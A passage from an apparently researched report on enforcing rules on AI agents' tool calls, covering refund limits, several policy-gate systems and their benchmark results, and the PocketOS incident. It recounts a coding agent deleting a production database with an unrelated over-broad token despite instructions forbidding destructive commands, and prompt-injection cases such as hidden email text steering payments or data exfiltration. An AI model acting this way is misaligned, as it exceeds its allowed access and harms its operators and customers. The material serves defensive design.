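| first, $150 | $0 | $150 | allow | allow |
| second, $150 | $150 | $300 | allow | allow |
| third, $150 | $300 | $450 | allow | allow |
| fourth, $150 | $450 | $600 | allow | refuse |

If the third and fourth calls arrive at the same time, the gate might read a total of $300 for both and allow both. It should therefore add each amount to the total when it allows the call, and subtract it only if the payment provider reports that the refund failed. A supervisor's approval of the fourth refund should not also allow a fifth. Yu and colleagues' gate uses up a confirmation each time it allows a change, so an agent that retries after a failure needs a new confirmation.

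The rule covers refunds, but the agent has other tools, and next month a developer may add one for issuing gift cards. The retailer needs a default for actions that no rule covers. If the default is to allow them, the agent can issue gift cards without limit until somebody writes a rule for that tool. If the default is to refuse them, the agent can't look up an order until somebody writes a rule allowing it. For tools that no rule covers, the retailer might reasonably refuse those that change or send something and allow those that only read its own records. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each organisation chooses the default.

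Exceptions need an order of precedence. In Palumbo and colleagues' system, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. If the retailer wrote one rule forbidding refunds above the limit and another allowing refunds with approval, the gate would still refuse an approved refund above the limit. The retailer would have to write the exception into the prohibition, so that it forbids refunds that exceed the limit and have no approval. In other systems, the first matching rule decides. A rule at the top of the list that allows approved refunds would work there, but it would also let an approved refund past every later rule, including the one about fraud alerts.

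Finally, the gate may be missing a fact. Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks while a condition holds, from a precondition, which blocks until a condition holds. The prohibition "refuse if today's total would exceed $500" and the precondition "allow only if today's total would be at most $500" give the same verdicts when the gate has the total. If the log is unavailable, the prohibition lets every refund through, while the precondition stops them all. Yu and colleagues' software is designed to favour preconditions for anything that requires a confirmation or authorisation.

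Reddy and colleagues made the opposite choice. If one of their gates crashes, the harness records the error and lets the call go ahead, so that a programming mistake can't cause new false blocks. That is sensible in an experiment, but a broken gate would then remove the limit on refunds. Blocking them would be better, since most customers can wait an hour for their money.

### Three forms of rule

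The simplest rules check one proposed call against the current state of the database. Reddy and colleagues write theirs as small functions that take the tool's name, its arguments and the database, and return "allow" or "reject" with a reason. The functions don't call a language model or change anything. One checks whether a flight reservation can be cancelled, given its fare, when it was booked, its insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of it. The daily refund limit can also be written this way as long as the database reliably records earlier refunds, in which case the gate doesn't need to keep its own record.

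Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give rules a fixed layout with a trigger, a check and a response. The trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the agent's surroundings or the end of its task. Their introductory example concerns money transfers: if the recipient is not a family member, the agent must ask the user before it proceeds. In the same layout, the refund rule would look like this:

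```
rule @daily_refund_limit
trigger IssueRefund
check
  over_daily_limit
  !has_approval
enforce
  stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", and the rule applies only if both conditions hold. Besides stopping the action, the possible responses are to ask a person, carry out another predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the situation. Re-examination returns the decision to a model, so it is not a gate on its own.

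A manager can read such a rule without being a programmer. But the name "over_daily_limit" refers to code that finds the customer, adds up the refunds and handles failures, and the rule is only as reliable as that code. In a test of code-running agents that covered 25 kinds of vulnerability, Wang and colleagues' rules intercepted more than 90 per cent of the unsafe actions. Each check took milliseconds.

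The third form concerns where data came from. Suppose a customer's email contains hidden text telling the agent to send the company's fraud file to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker plants in material the agent will read. The resulting email call may look ordinary. What makes it dangerous is that an untrusted message and a confidential file both influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues' software, called FORGE, keeps a graph of events, such as messages, tool calls and results, with a link from each event to the later ones that may depend on it. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. The one for this case reads:

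```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". Further rules define the labels. An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Secrets spread in the same way. FORGE can therefore follow an influence through any number of intermediate steps, including messages between agents.

This is more precise than "no Send after FileRead", because reading the public returns policy no longer stops the agent from sending email. But FORGE cannot determine which parts of the input a language model used, so it treats each reply as dependent on every message the model received. Once a confidential file enters a conversation, FORGE treats every later email in that conversation as carrying it.

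The refund rule in Datalog would be

```
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), OverDailyLimit(a), not HasApproval(a).
```

Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false. A missing approval therefore blocks the refund, which is safe, but a missing daily total makes "OverDailyLimit" false and lets the refund through. Palumbo and colleagues also note that the language has no built-in way to represent time, so anyone writing a rate limit has to program the date handling separately.

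One test applied an approval rule of this kind to a group of agents that assess drug side effects. Each agent needed a supervising agent's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels, and an approval did not carry over to a new session. With only written instructions, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With the rule they made none, and their answers were correct in all 15 runs either way. The rule increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because a blocked agent had to request approval and try again.

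### Why blocking raised task success

Reddy and colleagues found that their gates made an agent more useful, although one would expect gates to make it safer and somewhat less useful. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written company policy, and a program then compares the final database with the correct one. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and attempted 50 tasks five times each. It succeeded in 29.6 per cent of runs without gates and 42.0 per cent of runs with them. When they repeated the experiment with fifteen new runs per task, the figures were 30.8 and 43.1 per cent.

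The reason is that the airline's cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists, but not whether the policy permits cancelling it. The agent receives a normal confirmation and reports success. In 78 per cent of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the final database was wrong although no tool had returned an error. Once a forbidden cancellation goes through, the task has failed and the agent has no reason to reconsider. If a gate refuses the call, the reservation remains and the agent learns that something is wrong, so it can still take the right action.

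As this explanation predicts, most of the gain came on the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, which could be chance. Reddy and colleagues also tried gates on a retail version of the test, where the tools already reject most forbidden changes. Success there fell from 62.5 to 57.8 per cent, again within the range of chance, and a programming error in the gates explained much of the fall. If the retailer's payment provider already rejects refunds larger than the original payment, a gate that repeats the check adds little and can introduce mistakes.

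Part of the gain may come from the explanation that accompanies a refusal rather than from the refusal itself. Reddy and colleagues did not separate the two or test whether a stronger reminder in the agent's instructions would have worked as well. Agents also don't always recover after a refusal. In one task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times.

A refused call counted as a false block if it appeared in the benchmark's own correct sequence of actions.

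| What the gate checks | Refusals | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| eligibility for cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| reading a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| changes to basic-economy bookings | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Across all five gates, 63 of 320 refusals were false, and 40 of those came from the baggage gate. The overall rate of about one in five does not show that one gate was nearly always wrong and the most active one never was. Removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate, but removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. That was true even of the passenger gate, which had made no false refusals, so a correct refusal does not always help the agent finish its task.

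### Who writes the rules

Reddy and colleagues' gates were written by hand, which is practical for a handful of rules. An airline's or retailer's full policy may contain dozens, and somebody has to revise the code whenever the policy changes. Wang and colleagues instead had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for simulated household robots. About 96 per cent of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71 per cent of the hazards.

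Yu and colleagues' software, NOMOS, compiles a written policy into rules. It first splits the document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to tools and to a condition from a fixed list of conditions that people have already coded. Because the model's answers vary, the software runs this step five times and keeps the candidate rules that a majority of the runs produce. Ordinary code also checks that each rule can work. For example, it looks for rules that depend on an argument the tool doesn't have, or that require the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight.

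Of 79 candidate rules for the airline, 29 had a structural defect, and 10 rules remained after repairs, rejections and the merging of duplicates. When Yu and colleagues ran a separate compilation with all these checks turned off, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. With the checks on, the compiled airline rules did at least as well as 16 rules written by people.

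The gate still blocked some permitted calls. Yu and colleagues had a second language model review 109 refused calls from runs that ended successfully, and it judged 57 of them permissible. In 48 of those cases, the disagreement was over whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes or only one. Of the other nine, the records showed that the gate was right in six. It was wrong in the remaining three because the policy forbids changing the flights on a basic-economy ticket but allows a cabin upgrade, and the gate refused both. A fourth refusal of the same kind was also wrong, though the reviewing model had approved it.

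A fixed policy suits an agent with a fixed job, but is harder to write for a general assistant, which should send money when the user asks it to refund a friend but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft a new policy for each task before the agent starts. The model receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker's email can't influence the draft. The policy specifies which sequences of calls are acceptable. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first list the invoices, and may then make one payment, to Acme, for an amount that appears in the list. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list on a web page, the policy at first allows only fetching the page, and the model writes the rest once the list is known.

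Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely, then checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. The tasks came from two benchmarks: AgentDojo, which has 97 short tasks in banking, travel, chat and office work, and Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93 to 95 per cent of 949 attacks, depending on the model, while a plain list of permitted tools for each task ruled out 83 to 87 per cent. On the full Toolathlon set, where the attacks use tools that the task itself needs, the policies ruled out 65 per cent of attacks and the lists 32 per cent.

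The agents completed nearly as many tasks with a policy as without one. They completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo, and their results on Toolathlon were within 4 per cent. When a policy caused a failure, the model had often guessed wrongly about data it had not yet received. In one case the policy required a booking at "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On Toolathlon the agent got past 84 per cent of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, where a refusal usually blocked the one action the task required, an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 refusals.

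A policy that lasts for one task can't enforce the retailer's daily limit by itself. If the customer with four faulty items contacts the retailer four times, each conversation is a new task, and each new policy could permit $150. The retailer would still need a standing rule that keeps one total across tasks.

### Letting a model supply the facts or the verdict

Some conditions depend on the meaning of a text, so a language model has to interpret it while the agent is running. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to filling in a form. For example, the model might classify the source of an account number by choosing from a fixed set of answers. Ordinary code then applies the rules to the completed form and decides whether to allow the action. Before deployment, a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, checks whether any combination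 of answers would lead the rules to allow an action that violates a stated safety requirement.

If the solver finds no counterexample, the rules are consistent with those requirements for every possible form. The model may still fill in the form incorrectly. If it records that an account number came from the user when it came from an attacker's email, the code will return the wrong verdict even if the rules are correct.

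Zhang and colleagues' rules also did badly on unfamiliar tasks. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of less predictable tasks, an agent running on DeepSeek-v4-pro completed 76.7 per cent of tasks without a gate, 60.0 per cent with rules developed on similar tasks, and 10.0 per cent with rules developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded under the AgentDojo rules, but the agent completed too few tasks for the gate to be of much use.

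A model can also check the call itself. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate that combines ordinary code with a decision model, which answers fixed questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The code checks dates and amounts. The decision model answers questions such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation, and the gate treats an answer as "no" only if the probability of "yes" is 5 per cent or less. In a single trial of 50 airline tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate was 50 per cent without the gate, 57 per cent with the decision model alone, 68 per cent with the code alone and 72 per cent with both. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the code, but the trial was too small to determine the exact shares.

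A further test flagged every change once, without checking anything, and asked the agent to reconsider. This had no effect on GPT-4.1, but it raised gpt-oss-120b's consistent success as much as the full gate did, so that agent apparently benefited more from the chance to reconsider than from the gate's checks. On a set of telephone-support tasks, the gate improved results for all eight agents, but the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

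After sending a proposed change back twice, this gate also lets the next proposal through unchecked, so that it can't hold up the agent indefinitely. An agent that proposed a $900 refund three times in a row would therefore succeed on the third attempt. Such a gate is still a preventive control in HM Treasury's sense, but it is not a hard stop. For the refund limit, the retailer would want the code checks without this exception.

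### What the rules stopped and what they cost

The next table compares agents with and without a gate. The figures for τ²-bench are the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy, and the others are the share of attacks that succeeded. The last column gives the success rate on ordinary tasks without an attack.

| Rules | Test and agent | Violations or successful attacks | Tasks completed |
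|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | τ²-bench airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | τ²-bench retail, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% | 52.4% → 50.2% |
| Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo banking, Gemma 4 26B | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Palumbo and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
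| Zhang and colleagues | AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the agents and the attacks differ. In the last column, the differences for Yu and colleagues' rules could be due to chance, although on the airline tasks the gated agent was significantly more likely to succeed several times in a row. The reductions in violations and attacks are large throughout. On the airline tasks, part of the reduction came from the agent making fewer changes, 116 with the gate and 353 without, because the gate refused 226 attempts. On the retail tasks, the agent made almost as many changes with the gate (582) as without it (611).

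Agents completed fewer ordinary tasks under the rules in the tests with attacks, but mostly not on τ²-bench. Palumbo and colleagues found the same pattern. Averaged over three models, their rules raised success from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent on the retail tasks, but lowered it by 21 points on AgentDojo. On τ²-bench, an action that breaks a rule usually leaves the database in the wrong state, so the task would fail even if the action were allowed. On AgentDojo, the correct action can be indistinguishable from the attack. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. If an attacker had altered the bill, the agent would make exactly the same call. Yu and colleagues' rule permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, so the gate blocks the payment.

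A rule that blocks attacks can also block much of an agent's ordinary work. On AgentDojo's chat tasks, Yu and colleagues repaired a rule that had no effect because it checked for an argument the tool did not use. The repair cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57 to 14 per cent. An organisation in this position may do better to have a person confirm doubtful cases than to refuse them all.

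The delay depends almost entirely on whether a language model takes part. Yu and colleagues' gate takes about three millionths of a second per decision, and FORGE typically takes less than a thousandth. When Yu and colleagues replaced their gate with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change, the average run took 37 seconds instead of 21, with no significant difference in success. Drafting a policy for every task is even slower. Tiffany and colleagues' software took 43 to 100 seconds to draft one for an AgentDojo task, which was most of the total time. On Toolathlon, drafting took 148 seconds, and the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

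### Where rules fail

Wang and colleagues offer a condition for code-running agents that tests whether a command is "destructive", giving the deletion command as an example. That word doesn't make clear which edits to the customer database the retailer's agent should be stopped from making. Deleting a duplicate record counts as destructive even though it does no harm. The test could also miss an edit that overwrites every customer's address with a blank, because no records are deleted. The company could instead require approval for any edit that affects more than 20 records, or for any edit to a table without a backup from the same day. Either rule will sometimes give the wrong result, but people can predict when it will.

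Different readings of even a seemingly clear word can change the results considerably. The airline policy in τ²-bench requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The agent without a gate broke the policy in 66.3 per cent of its changes if every change needs its own "yes", but in 36.8 per cent if one "yes" covers everything the agent has just proposed. Whoever wrote the policy probably never considered the difference, but a programmer writing the gate has to choose one reading.

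Cases that nobody wrote down are harder to notice. Yu and colleagues' compiler left 40 violations in the retail runs, and 21 of them fell under two clauses for which it had produced no rule. In *Think Before You Act*, 42 of 101 incorrect calls violated none of the gate's questions, because the questions covered the company's policy but not the customer's request. A retailer that has thought carefully about refunds and email may have no rule about submitting a report on a police website.

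Yu and colleagues' banking tests closely parallel the refund example. Their rules stopped every payment to an attacker's account, including an attempt to split $30,000 into three instalments. But the rules allowed payments to anyone the user had paid before and didn't limit the total. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, one injected instruction led to four permitted payments of $10,000 each to a known payee, in a task where the user had only asked a question. A daily limit that counted earlier payments would have capped the loss, though it would not have detected the attack.

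A gate also enforces a defective rule exactly as written. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The compiler's first version of this rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. Yu and colleagues' checks caught this mistake because it is visible in the rule itself. But the checks examine each rule separately, so they can miss two sound rules that block each other because each forbids the tool that would satisfy the other.

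Other mistakes show only in use. A telephone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a well-formed rule that banned sending requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. In runs that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Before the retailer switches on the daily limit, it could replay last month's refunds in the same way and have someone look at each one the rule would have stopped.

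Replaying old records reveals rules that block too much, but it doesn't reveal missing rules, because they block nothing. To find missing rules, somebody has to go through the written policy and confirm that every requirement has at least one rule. Palumbo and colleagues recommend this for any policy that a language model has translated into rules, along with the reverse check that every rule has a basis in the text.

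## Where an action can be intercepted

So far, the retailer's gate has checked tool calls in the harness. A tool call only starts an action, because the harness then runs code that opens files and starts programs through the operating system and may send a request over the network. The request includes a credential, and the system that receives it either executes or rejects it. An organisation can therefore check an action at any of five points: the tool call, the operating system, the network, the credential and the receiving system. Different information is available at each point.

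### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database with a request that passed all five points. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage. That volume held the production database, the live one that customers used.

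The deletion took about nine seconds and a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands. The agent authenticated with a token, a string that works like a password, from a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove domain names, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes. The API did not require confirmation. The backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

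Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that Railway had restored the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said this took about 30 minutes once they were in contact. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that the company also keeps separate copies off site.

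The agent's instructions forbade destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had broken this rule and had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The agent wrote this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the call. But it suggests that the agent had a relevant instruction, which failed to prevent the deletion.

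### The tool call in the harness

A gate in the harness would have received the agent's request as a shell command. The command included the name of Railway's delete operation and the volume's identifier, so a rule could have blocked it or referred it to a person. But the command did not show that the volume held the production database, so the gate would have had to look that up.

The harness is the best place to judge whether an action fits the task. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for gates on agents, compares two ways to build a gate there. A gate inside the agent's own program can access the user's original request, the conversation and the agent's memory. A gateway, a separate server between the agent and its tools, receives each call with its arguments, but it receives the original request only if the agent's program passes it on. The gateway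 is harder to bypass, though, as long as the network offers no other route to the tools.

A gateway covers only tools that use its protocol, so direct web requests, database connections, file access and shell commands need a check somewhere else. The built-in gate can cover any kind of tool, but developers have to connect each new one to it. Errico rates the delay as low for the built-in gate and medium for the gateway, though these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The decision itself adds little delay unless a language model makes it.

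If the agent runs on a vendor's servers, the customer controls neither place. The vendor would have to send each proposed call to the customer's policy service and wait for the answer, and the customer would have to trust the vendor to do this for every tool. The specification's core requirements forbid letting actions through unchecked when the gate fails, but its description of the built-in gate allows it.

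AARM is still under development. Vanta, a compliance software company, donated it to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in April 2026 (Errico, 2026, *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*). The alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* lists Errico as one of four co-chairs.

### Typed tools and the general shell

A rule in the harness can use only the information in a tool's arguments. A typed tool such as "copy file" only copies files, and it has separate arguments for the source and destination. A general shell takes a single string of text as its argument, and that string can start any program on the machine.

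*Tether* illustrates the difference with an inventory file that an agent may read but must not upload. The agent first uploads a harmless status report to GitHub. It then copies the inventory over the report and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but a gate should allow the first and refuse the second. The paper gives policies for this example in three existing systems and compares them with its own.

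| Policy | What its rules can refer to | First upload | Second upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | folders, hosts and programs | allow | allow |
| Cedar | one request at a time | allow | allow |
| Dogwood with typed tools | arguments of earlier calls | allow | refuse |
| Dogwood with a general shell | text of earlier commands | allow | refuse only if the copy command matches the rule's text |
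| Tether | labels on files | allow | refuse |

OpenShell, from the chip maker NVIDIA, and Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, cannot connect the second upload with the earlier copying. Dogwood, also from Amazon, extends Cedar with a history of earlier calls. With typed tools, its rule can block the upload of a copy that the agent has not rewritten, for up to 24 hours after the copying. With a general shell, the rule must name the copy command exactly, and every other command with the same effect needs its own entry.

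Even with typed tools, Dogwood needs a separate rule for each chain of copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule for a single copy no longer applies. With *m* tools that can copy data and chains of up to *k* copies, the number of patterns to cover is

*m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ.

Covering chains of up to four copies made with three such tools requires 120 patterns. A single broad rule could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but this would also block a report that the agent copied from a public template.

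Amazon's Strands Box narrows the gap by giving Dogwood a shell that records which files each built-in command reads and writes. The shell doesn't record this for other programs it starts. Tether's developers wrote all of these policies themselves, so a Dogwood specialist might find better ones. But the main limitation seems real, because a history of calls doesn't label the data itself.

The retailer may be able to remove the shell. If its agent uses the shell only to restart a service and export a sales report, two typed tools could do both jobs, and the gate could check their arguments. The tools still need rules, because an agent with a typed "delete volume" tool can delete the wrong volume. This risk remains despite Abdelwahab's claim that Railway's predefined tools for agents make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue".

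### File and process calls in the operating system

A coding agent usually needs a shell to run commands. The programs that a command runs make system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. A gate on system calls can check what a command does, however the agent wrote it.

For the PocketOS deletion, the system calls would have shown one program reading the file with the token and another connecting to Railway. A gate on system calls could have refused either step, but the calls contained nothing about a database. Errico rates this kind of gate as the hardest to bypass and the fastest. Because it has no access to the user's request or an action's purpose, AARM accepts it only as a backstop to a gate that does.

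*Tether* tries to recover some of the missing meaning by recording each command's system calls as it runs and translating them into eleven kinds of action, such as read, copy, delete and upload. Its software runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system, so the command can read the real files but its changes go into a scratch area. A local proxy holds each network request while the software checks it against what the command has done so far, and the software then forwards or drops it. The software applies the file changes to the real system only if the policy permits every action, and otherwise discards them.

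Each file has a label, and so does the agent's working memory. The paper's example uses the levels Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. Let *L*(*f*) be the label of file *f* and *T* the label of the agent's memory. Leaving aside the labels of folders, the main updates are:

- reading *f* changes *T* to max(*T*, *L*(*f*));
- writing to *f* changes *L*(*f*) to max(*L*(*f*), *T*);
- copying *f* to *g* changes *L*(*g*) to *L*(*f*).

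The example policy allows an upload of *f* to an outside site only if max(*T*, *L*(*f*)) is Public. The inventory starts as Sensitive, so the report becomes Sensitive when the agent copies the inventory over it, and Tether refuses the second upload. This also works after any number of intermediate copies. Copying leaves *T* unchanged because the file's contents never reach the model, so the agent can still upload other public files. If the agent had displayed the inventory instead, *T* would have risen to Sensitive and the policy would have blocked every later upload to an outside site.

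System calls don't show what a program does with the data it reads, so if a script reads one file and writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This avoids missing a leak but causes some false blocks.

Developers write Tether's policies in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The team proved that adding a permissive rule never overrides an existing refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged. They also proved seven guarantees about the 24-rule policy they used in their tests, including that data labeled Secret never leaves the local network, however long the agent runs.

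The proofs cover the eleven kinds of action, but they don't establish that Tether translates system calls into those actions correctly. The team checked the translation by generating random file operations with known answers and by having an agent attack the system on ten tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it found.

The team measured Tether's performance by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. They compared it with Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews proposed actions.

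| Gate | Attack runs blocked, of 344 | Ordinary runs wrongly blocked, of 1,590 |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, with Tether's policy in its instructions | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

Of Tether's 74 false blocks, 50 involved edits to protected system files that the task had not called for, and 7 involved outside hosts that the task had not declared. A cautious company might want a person to review those 57 anyway. The other 17 came from commands, such as a search of the whole disk, that opened secret files without necessarily using their contents.

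The perfect score on attacks covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every kind of action involved. It excludes runs with background processes or database operations, which Tether can block only as whole categories. Tether could keep the retailer's agent out of the order database, but it couldn't distinguish deleting a table from correcting an address. The score also excludes attacks that depend on content, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The team estimates that 28.2 per cent of runs on one benchmark and 22.1 per cent on the other require a gate that can interpret content.

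The false-block rate may also be higher elsewhere, because the team refined its policy using benchmark runs. Even at 4.7 per cent, if one run in a thousand is an attack, a company would see about 47 false blocks for each attack it stopped. The tracing tool noticeably slowed the experiments; the paper gives no figure but suggests faster replacements.

### The network exit

A proxy at the network exit can check requests to outside systems from every tool and program on the machine. This works only if the firewall blocks all other outbound traffic and the proxy covers name lookups as well as web requests.

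Without decryption, the proxy can read a request's destination and size but not its contents. In the PocketOS case, this would have shown a connection to Railway's API. The API receives its commands at one address, and the request body names the operation, so changing a domain name and deleting a volume would have looked much the same. A list of permitted hosts could have stopped the deletion only by blocking all use of the API, which would have been reasonable if the staging task didn't need Railway.

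A proxy that decrypts traffic could have read the name of the operation and blocked only deletions. It still wouldn't have had the agent's reason for the request or, unless it queried Railway, the role of the volume. At the retailer, a proxy can't distinguish a $20 refund from a $900 one without decrypting the connection to the payment provider. With decryption, it could read the amount and apply the daily limit to refund requests from any program on the machine. The proxy adds a step to every request, and decryption adds some work to that step.

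### The credential

A credential limits which requests the receiving system will accept. Someone sets these limits when creating the credential, and they apply no matter which program sends the request or how the agent phrased the command. Checking the credential adds almost no delay, because the receiving system has to check it anyway.

Abdelwahab describes four kinds of access to Railway's API. A token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, optionally limited to one environment. The fourth kind, meant for outside applications, carries only the permissions a user has granted. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

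Crane is harsher, saying that tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource at all. The two disagree about environments, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention an ordinary token that permits some operations and not others. Whether a token can be limited by operation may matter more than the size of the account. A token for the staging environment would presumably have failed to delete a production volume. But PocketOS wanted to manage domain names, probably for its live service, and a token for the production environment might still have been able to delete the production database. A token limited to domain changes couldn't have deleted a volume in either environment.

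A credential doesn't reflect the circumstances of a request. If the retailer's token permits refunds, the payment provider will accept a refund for a kettle that the customer never returned. Errico recommends issuing a narrow token for each action so that the gate can check the circumstances first, but the agent must then wait for the new token before it can act. A company also has to account for every credential that the agent's processes can read, including those people created for other work and left on the same machine.

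### The permission check in the target system

Every route to a database ends at the system that holds it, so a check there can cover requests from agents, scripts and people. The system also has its own records of what a request would affect. Railway could have checked whether a running service was using the volume. But it couldn't tell the purpose of the request, because a valid deletion command from an agent looked the same as one from a script that was supposed to delete something.

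A check in the target has to apply to every way of requesting an operation. Volumes deleted in Railway's dashboard, the web page for human users, could be recovered for 48 hours. In *Postgres volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee explained that deletions through the API had no such window. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the window to the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). The window delays the commit point by two days but doesn't block the deletion.

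The target's permissions also have to govern reading. Platonov and Turner (2026), in *Access control for AI agents on Rails*, describe Ocean, an assistant that answers questions about the internal data of Evil Martians, a software consultancy. Ocean could write SQL database queries, and the software rejected any that would change data. Then the company moved its peer reviews into the same application. In a test on demonstration data, the developers asked for active review assignments with their feedback and scores. Ocean returned all of it, along with an unrequested column of reviewers' names.

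The test involved no attacker or hidden instruction. The read-only restriction worked, but it only prevented changes to the data. Ocean read the database with the application's access rights, not those of the employee asking the question. The retailer would have the same problem if its agent could read the whole customer table while chatting with one customer.

Platonov and Turner wanted to keep open-ended questions, so they extended the application code that already determined what each employee could see, rather than building a separate tool for each kind of question. Each table now has a policy that defines which rows and columns Ocean may return to the current user. For peer reviews, Ocean may return only the user's own assignments as a reviewer, including the due date but no feedback or scores.

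Ocean can still write free-form queries for tables that are open to all staff. The software identifies every table in a query and rejects the query if any of them has a narrower policy. To read those tables, Ocean has to use a second tool, which applies the policy itself and accepts only simple filters, a choice of columns, a sort order and a row limit. Ocean cannot query tables that have no policy. When the developers repeated the test, Ocean returned two assignments without the protected fields.

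The new arrangement takes more steps. In one example, Ocean made six tool calls to combine an employee's pending reviews with project data. It also refused some permitted requests at first. When asked for all reviews in the company, it replied that it had no tool for this. The developers fixed this without changing its permissions by explaining in its instructions that "all" meant all the rows the user was allowed to see.

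Some databases can apply such limits themselves. In Google's *The Private Vault*, a tutorial for a human resources assistant, the application sets the current user at the start of each transaction, and the database then filters the rows for every query. Trusted code has to set the user, because an agent that could choose the user could bypass the limits. The database also exempts a table's owner by default, so the designer has to turn that exemption off. Evil Martians couldn't use this method because its database, SQLite, doesn't support it.

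### Which check would have stopped the deletion

A suitable rule at any of the five points would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The rules differ in what someone would have had to know or provide beforehand.

| Point | Rule that would have refused the request | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| tool call | no volume deletion without a person's approval | a gate that recognises the operation in a shell command |
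| operating system | no reading of secret files | a label on the file that held the token |
| network exit | no contact with Railway's API | a task that doesn't need the API |
| credential | domain changes only | a token with that limit |
| target system | no deletion of a volume in use without a person's confirmation | a change to Railway's API |

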